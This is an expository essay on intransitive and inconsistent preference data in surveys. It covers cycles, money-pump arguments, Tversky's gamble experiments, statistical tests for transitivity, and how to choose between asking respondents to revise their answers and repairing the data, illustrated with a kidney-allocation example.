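# Inconsistent preference data: asking respondents to revise or having analysts repair

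## Inconsistent answers and the two ways of handling them

Preference data record what people choose, or say they would choose, among a set of options. Economists use these data to estimate how much risk savers will accept, and AI researchers use them to learn which outcomes people think are right. The data are inconsistent when one person's answers cannot all come from a single ranking of the options. An analyst who needs a ranking can either show the person the conflict and ask them to reconsider, or compute a consistent ranking from the original answers.

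Suppose a respondent has to advise a hospital on which of five patients should get one donated kidney. The respondent compares the patients two at a time, in all ten possible pairs.

| Patient | Years waiting | Young children | Age | Chosen over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | none | 58 | B, D, E |
| B | 3 | two | 41 | C, D, E |
| C | 5 | none | 27 | A, D, E |
| D | 1 | none | 63 | E |
| E | 1 | none | 70 | nobody |

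A has waited longest, B has young children and C is the youngest. The respondent picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. The other seven answers are consistent with one another. The respondent picks A, B and C over both D and E, and D over E.

Each of the ten questions is a pairwise comparison, which shows two options and asks which one the respondent prefers. The format suits preferences because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a preference evaluates one item relative to another, whereas a word like "good" evaluates a single item. To form a ranking, the separate comparisons must also be transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Transitivity is an axiom, a general rule that choices must satisfy under a theory of rational choice.

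A cycle is a set of pairwise choices that breaks transitivity, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, allows cycles of any finite length, defining one as a sequence in which the agent strictly prefers each option to the one before it, and the first to the last. If a respondent answers every pair and declares no ties, any longer cycle includes three options that form a cycle themselves, so checking triples is enough. Five patients make ten triples, and only A, B, C forms a cycle.

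Some surveys also ask how strongly the respondent prefers one option, which allows a stricter test. *Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees* (2021) distinguishes ordinal consistency, which is transitivity, from cardinal consistency, which requires the strengths to multiply. If A's claim is twice as strong as B's and B's is three times as strong as C's, then A's has to be six times as strong as C's. Someone who answers "three times" when comparing A with C fails the cardinal test but still ranks the patients transitively.

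The kidney respondent's ten answers need not include a mistake, because they all follow from one rule: if the waiting times differ by more than three years, the patient who has waited longer gets the kidney; otherwise the parent of young children gets it; and if that doesn't decide, the younger patient does. A beats B on waiting time. B and C are only two years apart, so B's children decide. A and C are also two years apart and neither has children, so C's age decides. Some people reason in roughly this way. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. One participant ignored a two-year gap in waiting time as too small and went by expected years of life instead. Another looked at years of life first, and at dependents only if the years were close. Neither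 produced a cycle in the interviews, which covered just three comparisons each, but rules that ignore small differences can produce cycles.

Cycles are only one kind of conflict. A respondent may also give different answers to the same question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), people faced the same kidney choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and their answers on controversial pairs changed about 10–18% of the time. A person may pick an option that is clearly worse than another. *Choose to Lose* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2017) found that most of the 23,894 employees it studied took a health plan that left them financially worse off than an otherwise identical one. A person's judgment of a case may also break a principle they have just stated. One participant in the kidney interviews found themselves weighing patients'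 future working hours "even though I said that shouldn't matter."

Cycles may well be the rarer problem. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), participants compared ways of dividing a budget, and most chose transitively within each group of alternatives. Far fewer kept the same order across groups when the researchers changed a weight used to build the alternatives. A survey that checks only for cycles would not have flagged many of the people whose order changed.

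### Why a cycle matters

The usual rule for choosing from a set is to pick an option only if the chooser prefers no other available option to it. No patient in the kidney case meets this condition, because the respondent prefers C to A, A to B and B to C, and prefers at least one patient to D and at least one to E. Counting the pairwise comparisons each patient wins does not help, since A, B and C win three each.

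A weaker rule removes an option only if some rival beats both it and everything it beats. It removes D because A beats both D and E, the only patient D beats. It also removes E. A stays because only C beats A, and C does not beat B, whom A beats. B and C stay by the same reasoning, so the rule narrows five patients to three.

Scores fail for a similar reason. Suppose each patient gets a number, and the higher number wins each comparison. The answers then require A's number to exceed B's, B's to exceed C's, and C's to exceed A's, which no three numbers can do. The best any list of scores can manage is nine answers out of ten, and three different orderings manage it:

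- A, B, C, D, E, which overturns C over A
- B, C, A, D, E, which overturns A over B
- C, A, B, D, E, which overturns B over C

This matters beyond kidneys because many theories and software tools represent preferences by giving each option a single number. One example is expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, which has transitivity as one of its axioms.

### The money pump

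The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is that they can lose a person money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates this with a new professor whose preferences among three job contracts form a cycle and who pays the dean $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the professor has the original contract and is $60 poorer.

The loss need not be in money. Suppose a hospital administrator shares the kidney respondent's preferences, acts on them, and has earmarked the kidney for A. A colleague offers to switch it to C, and the administrator agrees, preferring C to A. The colleague then offers B in place of C, and the administrator agrees again, preferring B to C. Finally the colleague offers to switch back to A, but with a delay that would leave the kidney in slightly worse condition, an outcome we can call A-minus. The administrator prefers A to B, presumably by some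 margin, and so should still prefer A-minus to B if the delay is short enough. The administrator accepts and ends up with A-minus, when refusing all three offers would have secured A.

One reply is that the administrator could have avoided the loss by reasoning backwards from the last offer, if they knew all three in advance. At the third offer they would take A-minus over B, so accepting the second offer means ending with A-minus. Refusing it means keeping C, which they prefer to A-minus, so they would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore means ending with C, which they prefer to A. They accept it, stop there, and lose nothing.

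This does block the argument as first stated. Gustafsson's answer is to change the order of the offers so that the loss comes first:

1. Accept A-minus now and finish, or go on to the second offer.
2. Accept B and finish, or go on to the third offer.
3. Accept C, or keep A with no delay.

At the third offer the administrator would choose C over A, so refusing the second offer leads to C. They prefer B to C, so they would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B, and because they prefer A-minus to B, they accept the first. This time foresight leads them to A-minus, although refusing all three offers would have given them A.

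An earlier money pump that worked against people with foresight relied on backward reasoning, which normally assumes that people would go on trusting their own rationality even at points they could reach only by acting irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this strange assumption by reordering the pump so that each choice the reasoning recommends ends the sequence.

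Another objection is that the administrator could adopt a plan, "refuse everything", and stick to it. That works only if it can be rational to refuse the third offer because of an earlier plan, while preferring C to A at the moment of choice. For most of the book, Gustafsson assumes the opposite, that only the options still open should count, and he defends this view separately. One could also object that "A-minus when I could have had A" is a different and worse outcome than plain A-minus, so the administrator need not prefer it to B. Gustafsson replies that if people may redescribe outcomes without limit, no pattern of choice ever breaks any axiom. I think this is a fair reply to redescription in general, though it leaves open how finely outcomes should be described. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, rejects the conclusion itself, arguing that rationality demands transitivity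 only in some cases.

Apart from these objections, the argument has two limits when applied to survey data. First, it concerns someone who really holds all three preferences and keeps them throughout the trades, and a respondent who ticked C over A because they were tired doesn't really prefer C to A. Second, it treats the three preferences symmetrically, so even a reader who is fully convinced learns only that one of the answers must be dropped, not which one.

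### Asking the respondent, repairing the data, or doing neither

In self-revision, the respondent sees their own conflicting answers and may change them, leave them or reject the rule the answers break. The kidney respondent would see the three answers about A, B and C side by side, with an explanation of why no ranking fits them. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, proposed a procedure of this kind for choices about risk because people's first, "untutored" choices may reflect mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, define a violation of an axiom as a mistake if the person would not maintain it after understanding the full implications of the axiom and of their choices. By this definition, judging whether choosing C over A was a mistake requires finding out what the respondent would do with that understanding.

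So self-revision requires access to the respondent, during the survey or later, and some of their patience. The request must also avoid pushing them to change their answers. People may change an answer because they think the researcher wants them to (a demand effect), and the revised answer is then weak evidence about patients. Simply asking "are you sure?" is not enough either. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, a window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials on any repeated pair, including pairs on which their answers shifted between sessions. Such a prompt shows people one answer at a time, so they can't see a cycle, which involves several answers.

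In analyst repair, a person or algorithm other than the respondent turns the conflicting answers into a consistent ordering. This needs no further contact with respondents, so it works on old data, anonymous data and data sets too large for anyone to go back over. *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026) is a typical example. Its researchers asked respondents to compare publication venues in pairs and used an algorithm called SpringRank to infer each person's ranking. The rankings contradicted 3.3% of the comparisons, and 55.7% of respondents had no contradictions. The researchers did not separate true cycles from cases where the algorithm had misplaced a venue, so the repair may have caused some of the apparent inconsistency, though at 3.3% this hardly matters for their purposes.

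An analyst who repairs inconsistent answers without the respondent must assume something about how errors arise. For the kidney data, changing as few answers as possible gives a three-way tie, since each of the three best orderings overturns one answer. To break the tie, the analyst must also assume which answer is most likely a mistake, and response times might help identify it. Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers were less stable on comparisons that took them longer and that they found harder, so an analyst might overturn the slowest of the three answers. *Time will tell* (2018) shows what an analyst can infer from choices and response times together, with and without assumptions about how the noise in choices is distributed. When three choices form a cycle, at most two can reveal true preferences, and if two do, transitivity implies that the third is misleading.

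Analysts who repair the answers assume that the respondent has a transitive preference to recover. If the respondent was following the three-year rule, none of the answers was a mistake, and whichever one the analyst changes, the resulting order is not one the respondent holds. Asking respondents to revise their own answers requires a weaker assumption, because a respondent who uses the three-year rule can say so and then decide whether they still like it after seeing what it does.

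The conflict can also be left unresolved. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, subjects left just over a third of their violations standing, even while saying that they wanted to follow the rule they had broken. Some conflicts may arise because the respondent has no settled view but the survey required a winner for every pair. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) studies such indecision, also with two patients and one kidney, where earlier work had looked only at strict preferences. An analyst can likewise leave the cycle among A, B and C unresolved and keep the rest of the ordering, in which all three rank above D, and D ranks above E. This partial ordering is faithful to what the respondent said, and for many surveys it would be enough. The hospital, however, still has one kidney and three candidates, and would have to choose among them by some other means, such as a lottery or a second respondent.

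## Telling slips from preferences that really are cyclic

Researchers should check whether a cycle is more than noise before they ask the respondent about it or repair it. People misread questions, press the wrong key and get bored, so someone with consistent preferences will sometimes produce a cycle by accident.

### How often slips alone produce a cycle

Suppose someone ranks A above B and B above C, and answers each of the three comparisons wrongly with probability e, independently of the others. Three questions with two possible answers allow eight patterns, and only two of these are cycles:

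- A over B, B over C, C over A. The respondent slipped only when comparing A with C. This has probability e(1 − e)².
- B over A, C over B, A over C. The respondent slipped on both of the other comparisons and got A against C right. This has probability e²(1 − e).

If a respondent ranks three options consistently but slips on each pairwise comparison independently with probability e, the three answers form a cycle with probability e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e). If one answer in ten is a slip, 9% of triples come out cyclic. Someone who flips a coin for every answer has e = 0.5 and produces cycles 25% of the time, the maximum under this formula.

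Longer surveys contain more triples, so slips can create more cycles. The kidney survey has ten triples, and a respondent with transitive preferences who slips on a tenth of the answers will produce 0.9 cyclic triples on average. A single cycle is therefore about what we'd expect from someone whose preferences aren't cyclic.

An analyst can estimate the slip rate, e, by asking some questions twice. The two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip, which has probability 2e(1 − e). Slips alone would make half that share of triples cyclic, or about 9% if 18% of repeated answers differ from the originals.

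This is probably an overestimate when the options are well spread out. A and C are further apart than either is from B, so people should make fewer mistakes comparing them. With a slip rate of 10% for neighbours and 2% for A against C, the chance of a cycle falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.98, or 2.6%. An analyst who finds far more cycles than e(1 − e) therefore has reason to look further.

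The number of cycles is still a poor measure of how inconsistent someone is. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, point out that one reversed answer among 102 options can create one cyclic triple or a hundred, depending on which answer it is. With five options ranked A to E, reversing A against C creates one cyclic triple, while reversing A against E creates three.

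### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce cycles that slips could not explain. He asked a few questions many times, because counting cycles in a long list of options does not work. With five options, at most half of all triples of options can be cyclic. With 21 options the maximum is only 29%, which is hard to tell apart from the 25% expected from random choice.

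He used five gambles, each of which paid either the stated amount or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble's card showed its payoff as a number and its chance of winning as the black part of a disc, so small differences in payoff were easier to judge than small differences in probability. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small probability differences between neighbours and choose the higher payoff, but to go by probability when comparing gambles far apart in the list. He called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder, and the kidney respondent's three-year rule is another example.

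Eighteen Harvard undergraduates attended a preliminary session. Tversky invited back the eight who chose the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and also chose e over a. They came once a week for five weeks and answered every pair 20 times, with unrelated gambles mixed in so they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. At the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

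Tversky counted a student as preferring x to y if they chose x more than half the time. He then tested weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time. A person with a fixed ranking who slips on fewer than half the trials of every pair will always satisfy this condition, no matter how many cycles appear in their individual choices.

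Six of the eight students violated the condition, all in the direction Tversky had predicted, and his test rejected it at the 5% level for five of them. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

The screening doesn't undermine the result for these eight, since Tversky tested them on new answers. But because of it, we can learn little from the experiment about how common such cycles are. The spacing of the options also mattered. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met the screening criterion with these gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky widened the gaps in probability.

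### People whose ranking changes

Weak stochastic transitivity protects against slips around a fixed ranking, but not against a ranking that changes. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with a student who lets his advisor choose between two meeting places, three times a week. She picks the alumni centre (A) over the library (B) two times out of three, the library over the coffee shop (C) two times out of three, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two times out of three. This looks cyclic, but she teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place. Her ranking is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. Every choice she makes is transitive. (The same arithmetic can produce a cycle in the pooled answers of several consistent people.)

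Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a test which assumes only that each answer comes from some transitive ranking, possibly a different one each time. For any three options, this implies

0 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Suppose a ranking gets one point if A is above B, gets one point if B is above C, and loses a point if A is above C. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is also above C, and the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If neither holds, C is above B and B is above A, so C is above A and the score is 0. If exactly one holds, the score is 0 when A is above C and 1 when it isn't. Every ranking scores 0 or 1, so any mixture of rankings has an average score between 0 and 1.

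The advisor just passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is the limit. A second professor in the example chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. He fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though his majority choices give the consistent order A, B, C. If he ranks B above A only 10% of the time and C above B only 10%, he can't rank C above A more than 20% of the time, but he chose C over A 30% of the time.

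Observed frequencies can fall outside these limits by luck, so the test also has to allow for sampling error. Tversky's original analysis did this incorrectly, using the usual chi-square distribution, which doesn't apply to conditions stated as inequalities. Regenwetter and colleagues report that Iverson and Falmagne corrected the error in 1985 and found that only one of Tversky's violations remained significant. In Regenwetter and colleagues' own test, six of the eight students broke at least one inequality, but only one did so significantly. The student who chose a over e only 15% of the time broke six inequalities, but by at most 0.15, or three answers out of 20.

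They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles converted to 2007 dollars, a second set with equal expected values and a third with prizes such as film rentals. Two of the 54 sets of answers broke the inequalities significantly, both from the same student, which is no more than one would expect by chance.

This is good evidence that Tversky had not found a widespread pattern, but weaker evidence that people's preferences are transitive. In simulations, the test correctly rejected 76.6% of 1,000 patterns drawn at random from outside the permitted range. But mildly cyclic preferences would be close to the boundary of that range, where a test with 20 answers per pair is much less likely to detect them.

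Someone who really does prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but slips on a third of their answers, would have exactly the same choice frequencies as the advisor. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) proves that when choices are noisy, choice data alone cannot separate a large class of cyclic preferences from transitive ones.

### Using response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, start by showing that someone can fail the inequality test without having cyclic preferences. A person with the fixed ranking A, B, C who slips 5% of the time when choosing between neighbours and 25% of the time when choosing between A and C gets 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which fails the test. That pattern of slips would be unusual, but the choice data can't rule it out.

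They solve this by also using the time people take to answer. For over a century, psychologists have repeatedly found that people make easy choices faster and with fewer errors, so slips should tend to be slow.

The method works as follows. On each occasion the respondent has some momentary leaning, a number that is positive if they choose x and negative if they choose y. The further it is from zero, the faster they answer. The leaning fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and its average is the underlying preference. An analyst sees only the choices and the times. They can infer that the respondent prefers x, or is at least indifferent, if for every time limit t

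(share of trials with x chosen within t) ≥ (share of trials with y chosen within t).

An answer of x within t seconds means that the leaning was above some threshold, and an answer of y within t seconds means that it was below the negative of that threshold. If x is answered within t seconds at least as often as y for every t, then leanings towards x are at least as common as equally strong leanings towards y at every threshold, so the average leaning can't be negative. If x is answered strictly more often for some t, the preference for x is strict.

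This also handles rankings that change between occasions. If the leaning on each occasion is the difference between two scores, the average leaning is the difference between two average scores, and average scores cannot form a cycle. So if the condition holds for every pair in a cycle, and strictly for at least one, a mixture of transitive rankings of this kind cannot explain it.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing datasets of lottery choices, both from experiments on transitivity. In the table, a "closed chain" is any series of options that returns to its starting point and so could form a cycle. The percentages are averages across participants.

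| | 60 participants, 960 answers each | 30 participants, 200 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Closed chains on which the method settled every pair | 20.8% | 54.3% |
| Share of those chains that were cyclic | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Share of violations of weak stochastic transitivity that the method confirmed | 19.2% | 39.6% |

The remaining violations are inconclusive, so the researchers treat their figures as a lower bound on genuine cycles, which seems too confident. The theorem is about the true distributions of choices and times, but the experiments provide only 12 or 20 answers per pair in each condition. One of the confirmed cycles in the second dataset depends on a participant choosing one lottery over another 60% of the time, or about 12 times out of 20. Someone choosing at random would pick that lottery at least 12 times in about a quarter of such runs. The estimates also come from lotteries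 that researchers picked because people might choose cyclically among them, so there is no reason to expect 14–19% in an ordinary survey.

Most surveys ask each question once, so they can't use this method. A cruder check is whether the respondent answered every question in the cycle faster than their own median time. In the two datasets, 54% and 90% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity met a similar criterion based on average times. A cycle that contains a slow answer is a better candidate for a slip.

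### Reasons a cycle may be sincere

The most common explanation for sincere cycles is that people use different features to make different comparisons. One of Tversky's students said he chose the gamble with the higher payoff when the difference between two gambles was small, and the one with the higher probability when it was big. When asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

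In Tversky's second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by scores for intellect, emotional stability and social skill. He again screened for students likely to cycle, keeping 15 of 36. Their choices were cyclic in 30.7% of triples. He would have expected 19.9% from noisy transitive choosers and 30.2% from people using the threshold rule. Afterwards, one student looked at his own cycles and said he must have made a mistake. When the experimenter explained the threshold rule, the student called it "a reasonable way to make choices" and said he had probably made some decisions that way.

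People can have cyclic preferences without ignoring any information. Suppose someone compares options feature by feature, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. Tversky proved that with three or more features, such a person's preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if every conversion is linear, so that a difference twice as large counts for exactly twice as much. Someone who gives large differences more than proportional weight uses all the information but will still have cycles among some options. His example is a car buyer who adds power steering, a radio and power brakes to a $2,089 car because each costs little compared with the whole car, ends up at $2,593, and would then rather have the basic model.

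However, there is evidence against the threshold rule as a general account of choice. Birnbaum (2010) tested lexicographic semiorders on choices between gambles and found that few individuals' data were compatible with any of them. The most common cycles that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found also involved small trade-offs that did not scale up. But in their main example, people gave up a little money for a little more probability at each step, the reverse of what Tversky's students did.

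Regret can also produce cycles. Suppose someone chooses between tickets whose payoff depends on the colour of a ball, with each colour equally likely.

| Ticket | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 | $10 | $20 |
| B | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| C | $10 | $20 | $30 |

Compared with B, ticket A pays $10 more on red and on green, and $20 less on blue. A person who would mind missing out on $20 on one colour more than missing out on $10 on two colours will choose B. By the same reasoning, they choose C over B and A over C. These choices form a cycle, even though each ticket offers the same three amounts with the same chances. Someone who picks whichever ticket is more likely to pay more has the opposite cycle, since A pays more than B on two of the three colours, B pays more than C on two, and C pays more than A on two.

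This second kind of cycle doesn't require the tickets to share a draw. Suppose one lottery pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, a second pays 1, 6 or 8, and a third pays 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries like these and found that a cycle can be the most common pattern of preferences over them. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Birnbaum has since argued that changing preferences combined with errors could explain these results.

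A cycle may also come from a respondent who has no preference to report. Most experiments on transitivity make people pick one option from every pair, and Regenwetter and colleagues think it unrealistic to assume that people are never indifferent or undecided between gambles with complicated trade-offs. Someone who can't rank three options and picks from each pair at random will produce a cycle 25% of the time. These cycles are no more mistaken than the rankings the same person produces the other 75% of the time.

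### Whether "better than" is transitive

Even a sincere cycle might be a mistake if "better than" is transitive. The moral philosophers Stuart Rachels, in *Counterexamples to the Transitivity of Better Than* (1998), and Larry Temkin, in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), question whether it is. If it isn't, a cycle could correctly describe how the options compare.

Their main argument uses a sequence of pains that starts with a year of torture. A slightly milder pain that lasts several times as long seems worse. A pain slightly milder than that, and again several times as long, seems worse still. After enough steps, the sequence reaches a faint headache that lasts for an unimaginably long life. If "worse than" is transitive, the headache must be worse than the torture, and most people think it clearly isn't. Temkin explains that the relevant considerations depend on which pains are being compared.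 Duration matters most between two similar pains, while intensity matters most between torture and a headache. He presents the argument as a conflict between transitivity and other convictions that are also very hard to give up.

John Broome, in *Weighing Lives* (2004), replies that transitivity is part of what comparatives mean. On this view, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, just as with "taller than". But a person's height doesn't depend on whom they are compared with, and Temkin doubts that the same is true of an outcome's goodness, so the analogy assumes much of what is in dispute.

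One could also reject one of the steps. Perhaps there is some level of pain below which no duration can make up for the drop in intensity. It is hard to say where that level lies, since the steps can be as small as we like, but the line could be vague and still exist. Tversky's work provides another reason to distrust the individual steps. People who treat each small drop in intensity as negligible, as the car buyer did with each accessory, would make these judgments about neighbouring pains whether or not the judgments were true.

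An analyst who assumes that a carefully considered cycle must contain an error is taking a side in an unresolved philosophical dispute.

### What to do with each kind of cycle

If the cycle is probably a slip, the easiest fix is to ask the same questions again without mentioning the conflict. With a slip rate of 10%, taking the majority of three answers to each question cuts the error rate to 2.8% and the chance of a cycle from 9% to 2.7%. If the respondent can't be reached, analysts can reasonably repair the data, because there is a real ranking to recover.

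When someone's ranking changes with circumstances, repairing their answers gives a ranking that holds only some of the time. Any order an analyst chose for the advisor would be wrong on at least two of her three teaching days. Asking a more precise question, such as where she would like to meet on a Wednesday, would be better.

If a cycle came from comparing options on different features or from regret, the analyst should ask the respondent about it if at all possible, because any repair would overturn an answer the respondent meant. Tversky's student first called his cycle a mistake and then defended the rule that probably produced it, so how the analyst explains the conflict may matter a lot. If the respondent understands the conflict and keeps all the answers, the analyst should leave the cycle alone and report it.

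Someone who couldn't rank the options in the first place needs a "no preference" or "can't decide" button. Asking them to resolve the cycle without one will only produce another arbitrary pick, and a repair algorithm would have to invent a ranking, so it is more accurate to leave those pairs unranked.

Researchers usually can't tell slips from preferences that really are cyclic if their survey asked every question once and forced a choice each time. Repeating a few questions, recording response times and allowing "can't decide" would all help, but researchers have to build these in before they collect the data.

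## Showing respondents their inconsistencies and letting them revise

If a cycle persists after a second round of questions and the researcher can still reach the respondent, the obvious next step is to ask about it. Self-revision usually takes four steps: the researcher finds the conflict, shows the respondent the answers that cause it, offers every way of resolving it along with the option of leaving it alone, and measures how often people change answers merely because someone asked.

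The procedure goes back to an experiment that Kenneth MacCrimmon ran with business executives in 1968. As Benjamin and colleagues describe it, the executives made some choices, read arguments for and against five rules of decision theory, and discussed the rules with MacCrimmon for about half an hour. He then let them revise their choices. Most of the choices agreed with the rules either from the start or after the discussion. Several later researchers worried that he might have unintentionally steered the executives. More recent experiments show respondents their inconsistencies on a screen, so that everyone reads the same words.

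### Finding the conflict

Checking every triple is easy with five patients. In longer lists the cyclic triples overlap, so a respondent who had to resolve them one at a time would keep seeing the same options. Benjamin and colleagues used an algorithm that combines these triples into a single question. It removes any option that beats all the others or loses to all the others, and repeats this with the remaining options until there are no such options or fewer than three are left.

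On the kidney data it runs as follows:

1. Among all five patients, nobody beats everyone, because A loses to C, B loses to A and C loses to B. E loses to everyone, so the algorithm removes E.
2. Among A, B, C and D, still nobody beats everyone. D loses to the other three, so the algorithm removes D.
3. A, B and C each win once and lose once, so the algorithm stops.

The respondent now has to reconsider only A, B and C, and the seven answers involving D and E stay as they are.

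With five options, the ones that remain are always exactly those involved in cycles, because two separate cycles need at least six options. With six or more, the algorithm can make the respondent rank more options than necessary. Suppose there were a sixth patient, F, and the respondent chose D over E, E over F and F over D, while choosing A, B and C over all three. No patient beats all the others or loses to all the others, so the algorithm stops immediately and the respondent has to rank all six, even though their choices between A, B and C and D, E and F were consistent. A researcher can avoid this by putting two options in the same group only if a chain of the respondent's choices leads from each to the other.

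Resolving one conflict can create another. When respondents compare the same options in two differently worded sets of questions, making the sets agree may introduce a cycle into one of them. Benjamin and colleagues therefore showed respondents the conflicts between wordings, then the cycles, and then checked for both again. Nielsen and Rehbeck drew up the whole list of conflicts before the first revision, so their subjects never saw any that the revisions created.

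### What goes on the screen

Once the kidney respondent has seen the three clashing answers side by side, they should be able to:

- change one or two of the answers, either of which produces a ranking
- keep the answers and reject the idea that they have to form a ranking
- keep the answers and go on liking the idea of a ranking anyway
- reply that they can't decide between some of the patients.

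Changing all three answers only reverses the cycle.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's screen followed this pattern, without the "can't decide" button. It showed a rule the subject had earlier said they liked, with the choices that broke it highlighted underneath. The text said that the rule implied a different choice from the subject's, without calling either one an error. Subjects could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. The researchers paid each subject for one randomly drawn decision, original or revised, so subjects had a reason to pick what they liked and no financial reason to be consistent.

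For cycles, Benjamin and colleagues instead showed participants the options that the algorithm had left, told them that the researchers couldn't work out how to rank these options, and asked whether they would like to do so. Participants could number the options from best to worst or tick a box to decline. This is simpler than sorting through up to ten pairwise answers, but the screen didn't show participants which of their answers clashed. Any ranking they gave was also automatically transitive, since a numbered list can't contain a cycle, and people who thought two options equally good had to number them in an arbitrary order.

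### Letting a rule choose

Nielsen and Rehbeck tested whether people agreed with a rule before showing them that they had broken it. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first looked at 18 rules, each presented as an algorithm that would choose for them. Coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries paying between $0 and $30. Under the transitivity rule, if you choose black over white and white over grey, the algorithm chooses black over grey for you. Subjects could select the rule or keep the choice for themselves. If a random draw landed on a rule that a subject had selected, the algorithm made that choice between real lotteries and the subject got the result.

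Eighty-three percent of subjects let the transitivity rule choose for them. They consented to a limited form of repair, in which an algorithm completed their ordering by supplying an answer they hadn't yet given. An analyst repairing a cycle has to overturn an answer the respondent did give. Like the money pump, the transitivity rule doesn't determine which answer that should be.

People might accept a rule just because a researcher offers it or because it saves them a decision. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck paired each of their six rules with a control rule stating the opposite. Under the control for transitivity, if you choose black over white and white over grey, the algorithm chooses grey over black. Only 11% selected it, so most of the 83% who selected transitivity weren't agreeing to everything.

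Benjamin and colleagues think the control rules don't fully solve the problem. They argue that a rule stated in general terms looks attractive while respondents overlook reasons they might have for breaking it in a particular case. Including a control rule that nobody would want doesn't help them notice those reasons.

The subjects then made 33 choices between lotteries. The researchers had picked many of these choices because people tend to break the rules on them. Agreeing with a rule didn't help people follow it. Subjects who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for subjects who had not selected it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

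People who had selected the transitivity rule violated it 41 times. The counts in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online appendix show that these violations came from two very different kinds of test.

| What the subject did | Three lotteries in a cycle | Price list | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 5 | 22 | 27 (66%) |
| Dropped the rule | 2 | 0 | 2 (5%) |
| Left the conflict | 2 | 5 | 7 (17%) |
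| Changed the choices but still broke the rule | 0 | 5 | 5 (12%) |
| Total | 9 | 32 | 41 |

The price list had six separate questions, each offering the same lottery (a 75% chance of $25 and a 25% chance of $5) against a sure payment, which ranged from $14 to $16.50. Someone who chooses the lottery over $15 but $14.50 over the lottery has broken transitivity, since they presumably prefer $15 to $14.50. This is technically a cycle, but few people would defend it once they saw it. The price list also explains the 12% who changed their choices and still broke the rule, because all six answers had to be consistent and it is easy to fix one and miss another.

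So the 66% mostly measures how readily people revise inconsistent choices in a price list. Only nine violations were cycles among three different options, like the kidney respondent's. Respondents changed their choices in five of the nine, and both cases in which someone dropped the rule are also among the nine. Nine cases are too few to show much about what people do with a cycle they might have meant.

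The comparison with the control rule has a similar weakness. Subjects who had selected the control for transitivity broke it 22 times and dropped it in half of those cases. They changed their lotteries to fit it in three cases according to the appendix, and in none according to the article. But Nielsen and Rehbeck couldn't construct a control version of the price list, so all 22 cases involve three lotteries. When only three-lottery cases are compared, subjects changed their lotteries to fit transitivity in five out of nine cases, and to fit its opposite, the control, in at most three out of 22. This still favours transitivity, but the evidence is much weaker than the headline percentages suggest.

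Fatigue may explain some of the conflicts that people left unresolved. Subjects faced six conflicts on average and as many as 22. They left 31% unresolved the first time a given rule led to a conflict and 40% the last time, a suggestive but not statistically significant increase. The pattern was much stronger in a second version of the experiment, where subjects had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves. They selected more rules to save the dollar, so they faced more conflicts, and the unresolved share rose from 33% to 65%. A researcher with many conflicts to show should start with the ones that matter most for the final ranking.

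Some subjects valued the chance to revise. When Nielsen and Rehbeck offered subjects a $1 bonus for keeping their original choices, 46% still preferred to have their revised choices count for at least one rule.

### Revising online

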